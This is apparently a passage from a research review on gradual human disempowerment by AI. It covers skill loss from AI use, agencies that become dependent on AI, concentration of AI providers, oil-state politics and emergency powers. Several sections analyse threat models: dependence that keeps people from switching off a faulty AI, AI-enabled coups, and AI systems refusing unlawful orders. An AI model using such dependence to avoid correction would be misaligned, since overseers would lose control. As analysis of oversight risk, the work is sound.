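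The effect of AI use on unaided skill may also depend on seniority. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that pattern is common, AI most helps people who are already skilled and does not help organisations train their successors.

### The essay-writing experiment

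The most publicized study is among the weakest. In a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record brain activity through the scalp in 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. The preprint calls this "cognitive debt" and reports that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it in a final session. Only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes.

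Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the study's small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and lack of transparency, and question whether others could reproduce its analyses. Even a flawless study would have limited relevance here if it only measured people while they used AI, because people usually think less about work they delegate. Only the session with 18 people addressed whether they could still do the work without AI.

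### Months and years of use

Longer studies mostly find some loss, but their designs are weaker or their results more selective. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring platform over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. A school that looked only at homework would have thought its pupils were improving. The study was observational, so other changes in students' lives may have contributed, but it is hard to think of another that would raise one score and lower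 the other.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly, unless they had also reached one of two elite competitions. Both competitions forbid AI, so the people who reached them may have used it to practise harder. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. However, those who wanted help may have been slower to begin with.

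### From students to whole societies

Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. AI companies can observe millions of conversations, but they don't know what their users could do unaided. Experimenters measure that, but with about a thousand people at most, usually students. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

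Time is an even larger obstacle. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and from today no new entrant learns to do a certain job without AI. In ten years three quarters of the workforce could still do the job without AI, and in twenty years half could. A survey of its members could therefore look reassuring for a decade after the profession stopped training people to work without AI. No existing study could detect this, because general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022.

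The trials also hold fixed many things that a society would change. Schools can bring back supervised exams, and employers may pay more for skills that become scarce. Fan points out that societies have historically recovered from technological upheaval through education, as each generation learned what the new economy needed. That works only if AI leaves the learning process intact. The AI systems will change too. Shen and Tamkin, like Contractor and Reyes, used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Better systems could be better tutors, or they could make it easier to avoid learning.

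### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation offers a longer record, because airline pilots have worked with highly automated aircraft for decades. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers said that excessive automation had weakened pilots' manual skills, citing Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016). In that study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Infrequent landings are therefore part of the cause, along with automation.

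Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual flying skills were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a concern for any plan to keep people as a backup, because AI takes over thinking more than manual tasks, and people who can't tell that the system is wrong won't know when to step in.

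In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Yet flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread. Some loss of manual skill can be acceptable, provided people keep enough of it to take over on the rare occasions when automation fails.

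Airlines preserve what remains of pilots' manual skill in ways that few other organisations do. A pilot sits in the cockpit throughout the flight, and the law requires regular checks in a simulator. No similar rule requires a benefits office to practise deciding claims by hand, for example by turning off its software for one morning a month.

### A thousand caseworkers

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if none of its staff lose their skills. Suppose an agency with 1,000 caseworkers introduces AI and stops hiring, and 10 per cent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After seven years, about 478 are left (1,000 × 0.9⁷). Over the same period, quicker decisions attract more applicants and the caseload triples. If the AI then stopped, each caseworker would have about 6.3 times the original load (3 ÷ 0.478).

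That figure assumes that the caseworkers are as quick as before. If disuse had made them 20 per cent slower, the figure would rise to the equivalent of 7.8 times the original load. The slowdown matters, but much less than the departures and the extra claims. Even if a study found that individual caseworkers' skills were excellent, it would therefore be weak evidence that the agency could do without AI.

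If the agency had replaced half of those who left, it would have about 698 caseworkers, each facing 4.3 times the original load. If it had replaced all of them, the load would still be three times the original. Retaining staff therefore solves only part of the problem once a service has grown to a size that only AI can handle.

Rebuilding would also be slow. The agency would need 3,000 caseworkers to handle the tripled caseload by hand. If each trained caseworker can teach two recruits at a time, training takes eighteen months, and nobody else leaves, the 478 could train 956 more in the first round. The resulting 1,434 could train the rest in a second round. The two rounds would take three years, and caseworkers who were teaching would have little time for claims.

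The agency's 478 caseworkers could still decide about 16 per cent of the claims. Even that might prevent the worst harm, if the agency can tell which applicants will go hungry without a quick answer and there aren't too many of them.

### What outages have shown

Large computer failures show how organisations cope when a system suddenly stops working. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. Many English doctors' surgeries turned to paper records and handwritten prescriptions, which they still had and knew how to use. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered faster from the same fault. Preparation and system design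 therefore made a large difference.

On 20 October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted websites, banking and messaging services in many countries for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to software that automatically manages internet addresses. Its engineers had to fix the fault by hand, which they could do because they still understood what the software was supposed to do.

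Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support staff whose AI assistant suggested replies. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, the staff still worked faster than they had before the company introduced it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This is encouraging for assistants that leave people in the conversation, but it isn't evidence about systems that handle conversations by themselves.

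All these outages were short, and most of the affected organisations had used computers to support their staff rather than replace them. A surgery can work on paper for a day because its doctors still see patients every day. An organisation whose AI makes the decisions would also have to find people to make them.

### A few providers behind many services

Outages spread widely when many organisations share a supplier. Thousands of AI products run on models from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of the computing happens in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hospital and its local ambulance service may buy AI products from different firms without knowing that both firms use the same model.

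Sharing an AI provider can make outages harder to cover for, even if they are no more frequent. Suppose ten public services each have their own system, and each system fails independently on one day in a hundred. Two or more will fail together on about one or two days a year, and all ten practically never will. If all ten instead use one provider that also fails on one day in a hundred, each service is still down for between three and four days a year, but all ten are down on the same days, so staff from one can no longer cover for another.

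A shared provider may well be more reliable than ten separate ones. If ten services each used to fail on one day in a hundred, and the shared provider fails on only one day in a thousand, each service has a tenth as many bad days and its manager has no reason to complain. But all ten services can now fail at once, and that risk shows up only when someone looks at them together.

An organisation can run an openly available model on its own machines, which protects it if the developer withdraws its service but not if the model is flawed. A thousand copies of one model are likely to misread a law in the same way, which may look like consistency, whereas a thousand caseworkers who misread it will do so in different ways, and appeals will expose the disagreement. Fallback plans can also share a weakness, for example if ten agencies are all counting on the same contractors.

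### Able to stop, but unable to afford it

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the ability to switch off an AI system is reassuring only if people will identify the danger in time, the danger sits in components they can reach, and stopping the system won't create a greater hazard. Dependence on the system undermines the last condition, even when the system has no means or inclination to resist.

As an agency comes to depend more on an AI system, a conscientious director will tolerate more errors from it. Suppose each caseworker at the illustrative agency originally decided 20 claims a week, so the agency handled 20,000, and it now receives 60,000. Someone then discovers that its AI system is wrongly refusing 2 per cent of these claims, or 1,200 a week. The director has the authority to switch the system off immediately, but her 478 caseworkers can decide only 9,560 claims a week, so more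 than 50,000 people a week would join a queue. She will probably leave the faulty system running while the supplier looks for a repair, and she may be right to. Seven years earlier, when the staff could handle every claim, she would have switched it off without much thought.

Switching the system off would also not undo its past decisions. People it has already refused may have lost their homes, and other agencies may have acted on the refusals. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, and here the process includes every office that relied on the system's decisions.

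The director has a better option if she can find out which claims the fault affects. If it affects only claims about one kind of illness, and these make up 5 per cent of the total, her staff can take over those 3,000 claims a week and leave the rest to the system. But someone has to understand the law and the system well enough to identify the affected claims. Pilots in the Boeing simulator found that kind of diagnosis harder than flying the aircraft, and caseworkers who have spent seven years approving recommendations may find it even harder.

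## Whether governments stay answerable once they need citizens less

If AI can do the work of caseworkers, a government may eventually need neither their labour nor the taxes on their wages. According to the drift argument, governments serve people largely because they need their work, money and military service, a mechanism termed implicit alignment. This historical claim can be checked against the growth of representation in Europe and the record of states that depend on oil revenue.

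### War, taxes and parliaments

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes its history from the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers fought one another constantly, and war became more expensive as armies grew. Rulers had to get money, food and recruits from reluctant subjects. Seizing these was slow and provoked revolts, so rulers often bargained, offering concessions such as a parliament that had to approve new taxes. Charles I of England ruled without a parliament for eleven years, but he had to call one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Mass armies later extended the bargain to poorer people. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war that had relied on millions of them.

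Tilly didn't think rulers' need for their people always produced representation. In Russia, which had few rich cities to tax or borrow from, rulers helped landlords bind peasants to the land and took soldiers by force. Serfs lacked the leverage of merchants, who could refuse a loan or move their money abroad. Tilly also observed that many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and training from foreign powers, so their rulers could build strong armies without bargaining with their own people. The drift theorists fear that AI could free rulers from that bargaining in a similar way.

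Europe's experience may not generalise. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountability. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, but the revolts didn't turn into pressure for democracy.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). In Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the money, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help to produce it. Luciani contrasted states that tax production at home with states that mainly hand out income from abroad. A government that depends on taxes loses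 revenue if its people become poorer, while one that depends on oil may lose very little.

Such a government can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for a large security force. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, write that scholars summed up the theory in the slogan "no representation without taxation."

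Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He estimated how strongly a state's reliance on oil exports predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He allowed for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private owners.

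Ross found much less support for taxation as the explanation. When he controlled for the share of each government's revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and goods, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending shrank it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. Most of the effect therefore had some other cause, or these measures captured the causes badly. He reported in a footnote that oil's effect lost statistical significance in a model with country fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time.

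### The dispute over the oil curse

That footnote matters because a country may have been autocratic for reasons much older than its oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove such differences by comparing countries with their own past, using data back to 1800. Greater resource wealth went with less democracy in eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

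Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a resource curse that began around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The dataset therefore combines about 175 years when governments mostly did not receive the profits with about 30 when they did.

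Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but after 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The size of the effect is less certain. In one of their models, an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the curse began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

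Evidence from the reverse case, in which oil income falls, is perhaps more persuasive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 oil producers whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these producers. Government revenue fell, protests became more common and elections more competitive, while state violence did not increase. Other changes could have coincided with each peak, and Andersen and colleagues are cautious about causation, but the pattern is what the drift theorists' premise predicts when a government starts to need its citizens again.

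Smith and Waldner are not convinced that the oil curse is general. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it partly reflects survivorship bias, since the small Gulf monarchies are in the data only because they survived as separate states. Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

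Ross later defended a narrower claim, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer (*The Politics of the Resource Curse*, 2013). This supports the drift argument less than it seems to, because the argument holds only if existing democracies stop answering to their citizens. Andersen and Ross note that in other studies oil income has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

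### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, it already had a parliament more than 150 years old, more than 50 years of universal suffrage and a civil service with little corruption. Its government saves most of its oil revenue in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, limits annual spending from the fund and still taxes wages and consumption heavily. So Norway escaped the resource curse partly because it never became the kind of state the theory describes. But keeping those taxes when oil could have replaced many of them was a political choice, and Norway's institutions made that choice easier.

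Kuwait found oil before it had comparable institutions. Its rulers had depended on merchants for revenue, and the merchants expected a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Kuwait later had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024. The government has not left its citizens destitute, even though it doesn't need their money. They pay no income tax and receive generous public services.

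Oil-rich governments differ widely in how well they look after their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences mainly by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, and rulers in that position have a strong reason to win people over.

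Norway was richer than Kuwait, as well as having different institutions, and in Ross's model the same oil field harms democracy much less in a richer country. A discovery worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000.

Brazil allows a cleaner test because its towns receive offshore oil royalties under a formula based on location, population and the price of oil, none of which a mayor can control. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities. Royalties helped incumbents win re-election mainly where local institutions were weak. In those towns, politicians hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Elsewhere, councils, courts and auditors could apparently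 restrain them. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, found a similar pattern across 12 countries. Oil usually made countries less democratic in the long run, but not those that were already highly democratic.

Countries may be able to escape the political resource curse without having strong institutions before oil revenue arrives. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) counts Timor-Leste among the countries that escaped, although it became independent only in 2002 and depends on oil more than almost any other country. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) also finds that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory would predict, but Guyana has produced oil only since 2019.

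### People who refuse orders

A ruler has to fear a revolt only if soldiers and police might not put it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government can't treat too badly the groups its troops come from, since the troops might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. In August 1991, Communist hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

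Refusing an order often fails to stop it from being carried out. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the rest of the army obeyed. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Officials can quietly refuse to carry out an order. In 1972 an aide to President Nixon gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service a list of hundreds of people who supported Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. He locked the list in a safe and later gave it to Congress. An AI system that selected tax returns for audit could have begun selecting those people's returns the same afternoon.

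Automation also reduces the number of people who know about an illegal order. Suppose a secret surveillance programme needs 500 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is more than 99 per cent. If software lets ten people run the programme, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. A careful leader would lower it further by choosing people who were unlikely to talk.

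Armies have begun to replace soldiers on the battlefield with remotely operated machines. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes a Ukrainian assault in December 2024 in which armed ground vehicles and drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainian soldiers present. But soldiers piloted the machines, and a pilot can refuse to fire on a crowd just as a rifleman can. Soldiers' ability to refuse stops being a check only if the machines choose their own targets or one pilot can control a great many of them. Severini expects robotic warfare to shift power from citizens to the firms that supply the robots. A supplier might refuse to help with a coup, or it might ask for something in return.

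Soldiers may also matter less if governments coerce people in other ways. Brooks (2025) argues in the journal *Dædalus* that AI, cyberattacks and financial manipulation offer new means of mass coercion outside the armed forces. For example, a government that can freeze every protester's bank account may not need soldiers to shoot at protesters.

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders if their developers built them to, as Davidson proposes in his work on AI-enabled coups. A well-designed system might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. But the protection would depend on whoever controls the system's instructions, because they could change every copy at once, which is hard to do with thousands of people who each make up their own minds.

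### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the rentier theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence would resemble oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners will not need ordinary people to produce income from it.

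Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Once AI does the work, that return disappears, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to stop paying for things that make people productive. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools.

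They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that affects oil states. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and has reason to develop other industries before its wells run dry. AI might replace those people, and it doesn't run out. The countries Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic as their oil revenue fell, but an AI-funded government might never face such a decline.

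Drago and Laine describe two ways out: institutions strong enough to share the income, and an economy that keeps human work at its centre. Their example of strong institutions is Norway, which they contrast with the Democratic Republic of Congo. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. The Brazilian study partly answers this objection because it compares towns within one country. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a similar danger, in which AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but presents it as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very damaging.

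### How far would tax revenue shift?

The US federal government raises most of its revenue from taxes on work, so automation would have to change its finances a great deal before it stopped depending on workers. According to the Congressional Budget Office, in the 2024 fiscal year about 49 per cent of federal revenue came from individual income tax, 35 per cent from payroll taxes, 11 per cent from corporate income tax and 5 per cent from other sources such as customs duties. If three quarters of individual income tax falls on earnings from work and the rest on income from capital, work supplies about $72 of every $100 of revenue, and capital, including corporate income tax, supplies about $23.

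*Gradual Disempowerment* puts labour's share of the American economy at around 60 per cent, where it has stayed for over a century. Suppose that share halves to 30 per cent and capital's rises from 40 to 70 per cent, while total income, the tax rate on each kind of income and other revenue stay the same.

| Revenue from | Now | After labour's share halves | If higher capital taxes fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
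| Work | $72 | $36 | $36 |
| Capital | $23 | $40 | $59 |
| Other sources | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Total | $100 | $81 | $100 |
| Work's share of revenue | 72% | 44% | 36% |

The US government would lose about a fifth of its revenue and would have to raise tax rates on capital by almost half to recover it. If it raised them evenly, corporate tax would supply about 28 per cent of revenue. Drago and Laine put Norway's reliance on oil at about 30 per cent and Saudi Arabia's at 75 per cent. Even after an unprecedented fall in labour's share, the United States would look more like Norway than Saudi Arabia, and a general strike would still threaten over a third of its revenue.

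The calculation probably understates the shift. American income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, so halving people's wages would more than halve the tax on them. Economic growth would not change the percentages, but if the economy doubled, taxes on work would raise as many dollars as they do now, and the government might be reluctant to lose them.

### Where AI differs from oil

Oil money seems to have done political damage when it went directly to governments. Profits from AI would go first to companies, perhaps thousands of them if firms throughout the economy use AI to cut their costs. A government that taxes many firms needs their cooperation, because they can lobby, hide their profits or move abroad. This gives the firms leverage over the state, but it doesn't necessarily give ordinary citizens any. In Tilly's account, merchants won concessions centuries before labourers did.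 If a handful of AI developers made most of the profit, a government could take them over, as oil states took over foreign oil companies in the 1970s.

Citizens could also receive income from owning part of the AI economy, and people defend income even when they have not worked for it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment account since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and two years later voters elected a candidate who promised to restore it, but the legislature has kept payments below what the old formula would provide.

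The strongest objection to the comparison with Saudi Arabia is that no party competes for votes there, while most of the countries leading in AI, with the exception of China, already hold competitive elections. In Britain, competition for pensioners' votes has been worth a lot of money to them. Since 2010, governments of both main parties have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent, and have broken that promise only once. But a government with an automated bureaucracy and police force would need far fewer people's help to ignore an election result it disliked.

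## What emergency powers have done to democracies

A leader who wants to act without other people's agreement can often do so lawfully by declaring a state of emergency. *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that about nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016. People who fear emergency rule after an AI crisis tend to assume that emergencies damage democracy and that governments keep their emergency powers once the danger has passed. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more thoroughly than the second.

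### Sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

Lührmann and Rooney measure democratic erosion using data from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which combines the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. In the first version of their research, described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* (2019), they counted 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most an elected government gradually weakened the limits on its own power. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and estimated how much more likely decline was during an emergency,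 allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

That first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the change must come from a revised model or revised coding of the cases. Both reach the same conclusion, but the size of the increase is only approximate because it changed so much between drafts.

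How much a 75 per cent increase matters depends on how often democracies erode in ordinary times. Sixty countries over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years. If all 54 cases fell within them, about two democracies in every hundred began to erode each year. If the yearly chance without an emergency is 2 per cent, a 75 per cent increase raises it to 3.5 per cent. A year of emergency rule in 100 democracies would then lead to one or two extra cases of erosion, and more than 95 of the democracies would not begin to erode that year. Over a two-year emergency, the chance would rise from about 4 per cent to 7 per cent.

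This calculation is rough. Many of the 60 countries were democracies for only part of the period, so the true base rate is probably higher, and doubling it would double the number of extra cases. The average also combines very different events, since governments may declare emergencies over floods or armed uprisings.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that when an emergency coincided with a significant decline in democracy, the democracy later collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. That is only slightly above the usual rate for declining democracies. Boese and colleagues (2021) found in *How Democracies Prevail* that only about one democracy in five avoids breakdown once decline is under way. Emergencies may therefore matter more for whether a decline begins than for how it ends.

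### Does the emergency do the damage?

The title of Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 paper compares a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make the patient worse. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and that intention would then explain both the emergency and the decline. A civil war or a banking collapse might also damage democracy even if no one declares an emergency. Controlling for development and inequality doesn't rule out either possibility, and Lührmann and Rooney write only that emergencies "coincide with democratic decline."

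Turkey's state of emergency seems to have been both a symptom of democratic decline and an accelerator of it, and the two roles are hard to separate. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. By early 2019 his government had jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency did not start Turkey's decline, because Erdoğan had been tightening his control over the media and the judiciary for years before the coup attempt. But it allowed him to do in months what would otherwise have taken many separate laws and court cases.

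Natural disasters offer a better test because governments can't choose when they happen. Bjørnskov and Voigt examined disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and how much power it then gained, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. Basic human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier, and the effect was larger in more serious disasters.

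They also found that disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power, even allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. Such powers are meant to save lives. Some governments may have spent the emergency silencing critics instead of rescuing people. In the early 1930s, the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane to declare martial law, impose emergency taxes and entrench his rule.

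But badly administered countries may also be more likely to write sweeping powers into their constitutions, and they would handle an earthquake poorly whatever the constitution said. Bjørnskov and Voigt partly compare different countries, so they can't fully rule this out. Research on oil and democracy has the same problem. The disaster study is therefore stronger evidence that extra powers often fail to help than that they cause deaths.

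### How long the powers last

In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) follow South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey over many years. This helps show whether governments give their emergency powers back, which a study of decline alone can't. All five countries had been democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. The comparison shows how emergency powers can outlast their original purpose, but not how often emergencies lead to decline, because Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries that had declined. They stress that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

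In Turkey the emergency ended after two years, but its powers largely survived. During the emergency, the government held a referendum on a new constitution, with political activity restricted and little public debate. Since 2018 that constitution has let the president govern by decree without an emergency.

From 2015, Hungary's government justified emergency rule with a series of emergencies, some of them overlapping, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. It declared the emergency over Ukraine in May 2022, about a week before the pandemic emergency was due to lapse. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, these emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

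An expiry date on emergency powers helps only if somebody is willing to let them expire. El Salvador's legislature approved a 30-day state of exception in March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in a weekend, and then renewed it month after month for years. The police and army have arrested tens of thousands of people, many without much evidence. Killings fell sharply and the policy is popular, so legislators have had little reason to vote against it.

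Other emergencies did end. Indira Gandhi ruled India under one for 21 months from 1975, jailed her opponents and had the constitution amended to limit judicial review of emergency declarations. She then called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost. Her successors reversed the amendment. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers against lorry drivers blockading the capital, and banks froze some protesters' accounts without a court order. The government gave up the powers after nine days, and a federal court later ruled that their use was unjustified.

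An emergency's length is also a poor measure of its harm. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every American president since has renewed it. It mostly authorises sanctions, and American elections have continued. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe the "ratchet effect" that the economist Robert Higgs documented in the United States, in which public spending rises in a crisis and doesn't return to its earlier level. A permanently larger budget may be wasteful, but voters can still elect a government that will cut it. Powers over opponents, journalists and courts are more dangerous because a government can use them to weaken the people who would otherwise take those powers away.

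### What happened to the pandemic powers

COVID-19 allows unusually good comparisons between countries because the same shock reached nearly all of them within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt count 99 governments that declared an emergency in the spring of 2020. The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* reports that this wave had as many declarations as the whole previous decade. Weak democracy, poor preparation and imitation of neighbouring countries all help to explain which governments declared one. In an AI crisis, governments could also imitate their neighbours and declare emergencies, even in countries where the crisis had done little damage.

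Many governments abused their emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Censorship was the most commonly reported abuse. Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia suspended their parliaments, and Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations. V-Dem listed nine signs that a government was violating democratic standards, one of which was expanding executive power without an end date and oversight. Violations don't seem to have saved lives. Maerz and colleagues (2020), whom Bjørnskov and Voigt cite, found no relationship between violations and countries' reported Covid-19 deaths, though some of the worst violators may have reported deaths less honestly.

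*The Bound Executive* (2021) argues that judges, legislators and regional governments continued to restrain the executive in many countries during the pandemic, contrary to the common view that nobody can do so in a crisis. *States of emergency* (2020) is also fairly optimistic, pointing to governments that explained their decisions openly and changed measures that weren't working. Both studies appeared during the pandemic, so they provide evidence about oversight but not about whether governments gave their emergency powers back.

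Most governments gave up their COVID-19 emergency powers. By mid-2023, after the World Health Organization had ended its global emergency, few countries still had one in force. The United States ended its own in April 2023 after Congress voted to do so. The clearest exceptions were powers that governments had found other uses for. American border officials used a public health order from March 2020 to expel migrants until May 2023, long after most other pandemic restrictions had ended, and Hungary replaced its pandemic emergency with a different one.

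This record counts against the view that governments almost always keep emergency powers. But governments could relax restrictions partly because vaccines and immunity made the virus less dangerous, and because people badly wanted to return to normal life. Neither would help end restrictions if the danger were one of Bostrom's permanent vulnerabilities, or if the restrictions fell on a few companies and on people the public disliked.

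### Legal designs and abuse

Some declarations of emergency are themselves unlawful. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations and judged 115, or about 13 per cent, to be unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Governments were also more likely to act unlawfully after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

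Bjørnskov and colleagues looked more closely at 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful declarations were more common in countries in recession and in countries whose constitutions allowed emergencies on more grounds. The second result is surprising, since a longer list of grounds should make it easier to find a legal one. Perhaps a long list encourages governments to think of emergencies as an ordinary way to govern, which makes them careless about the other rules.

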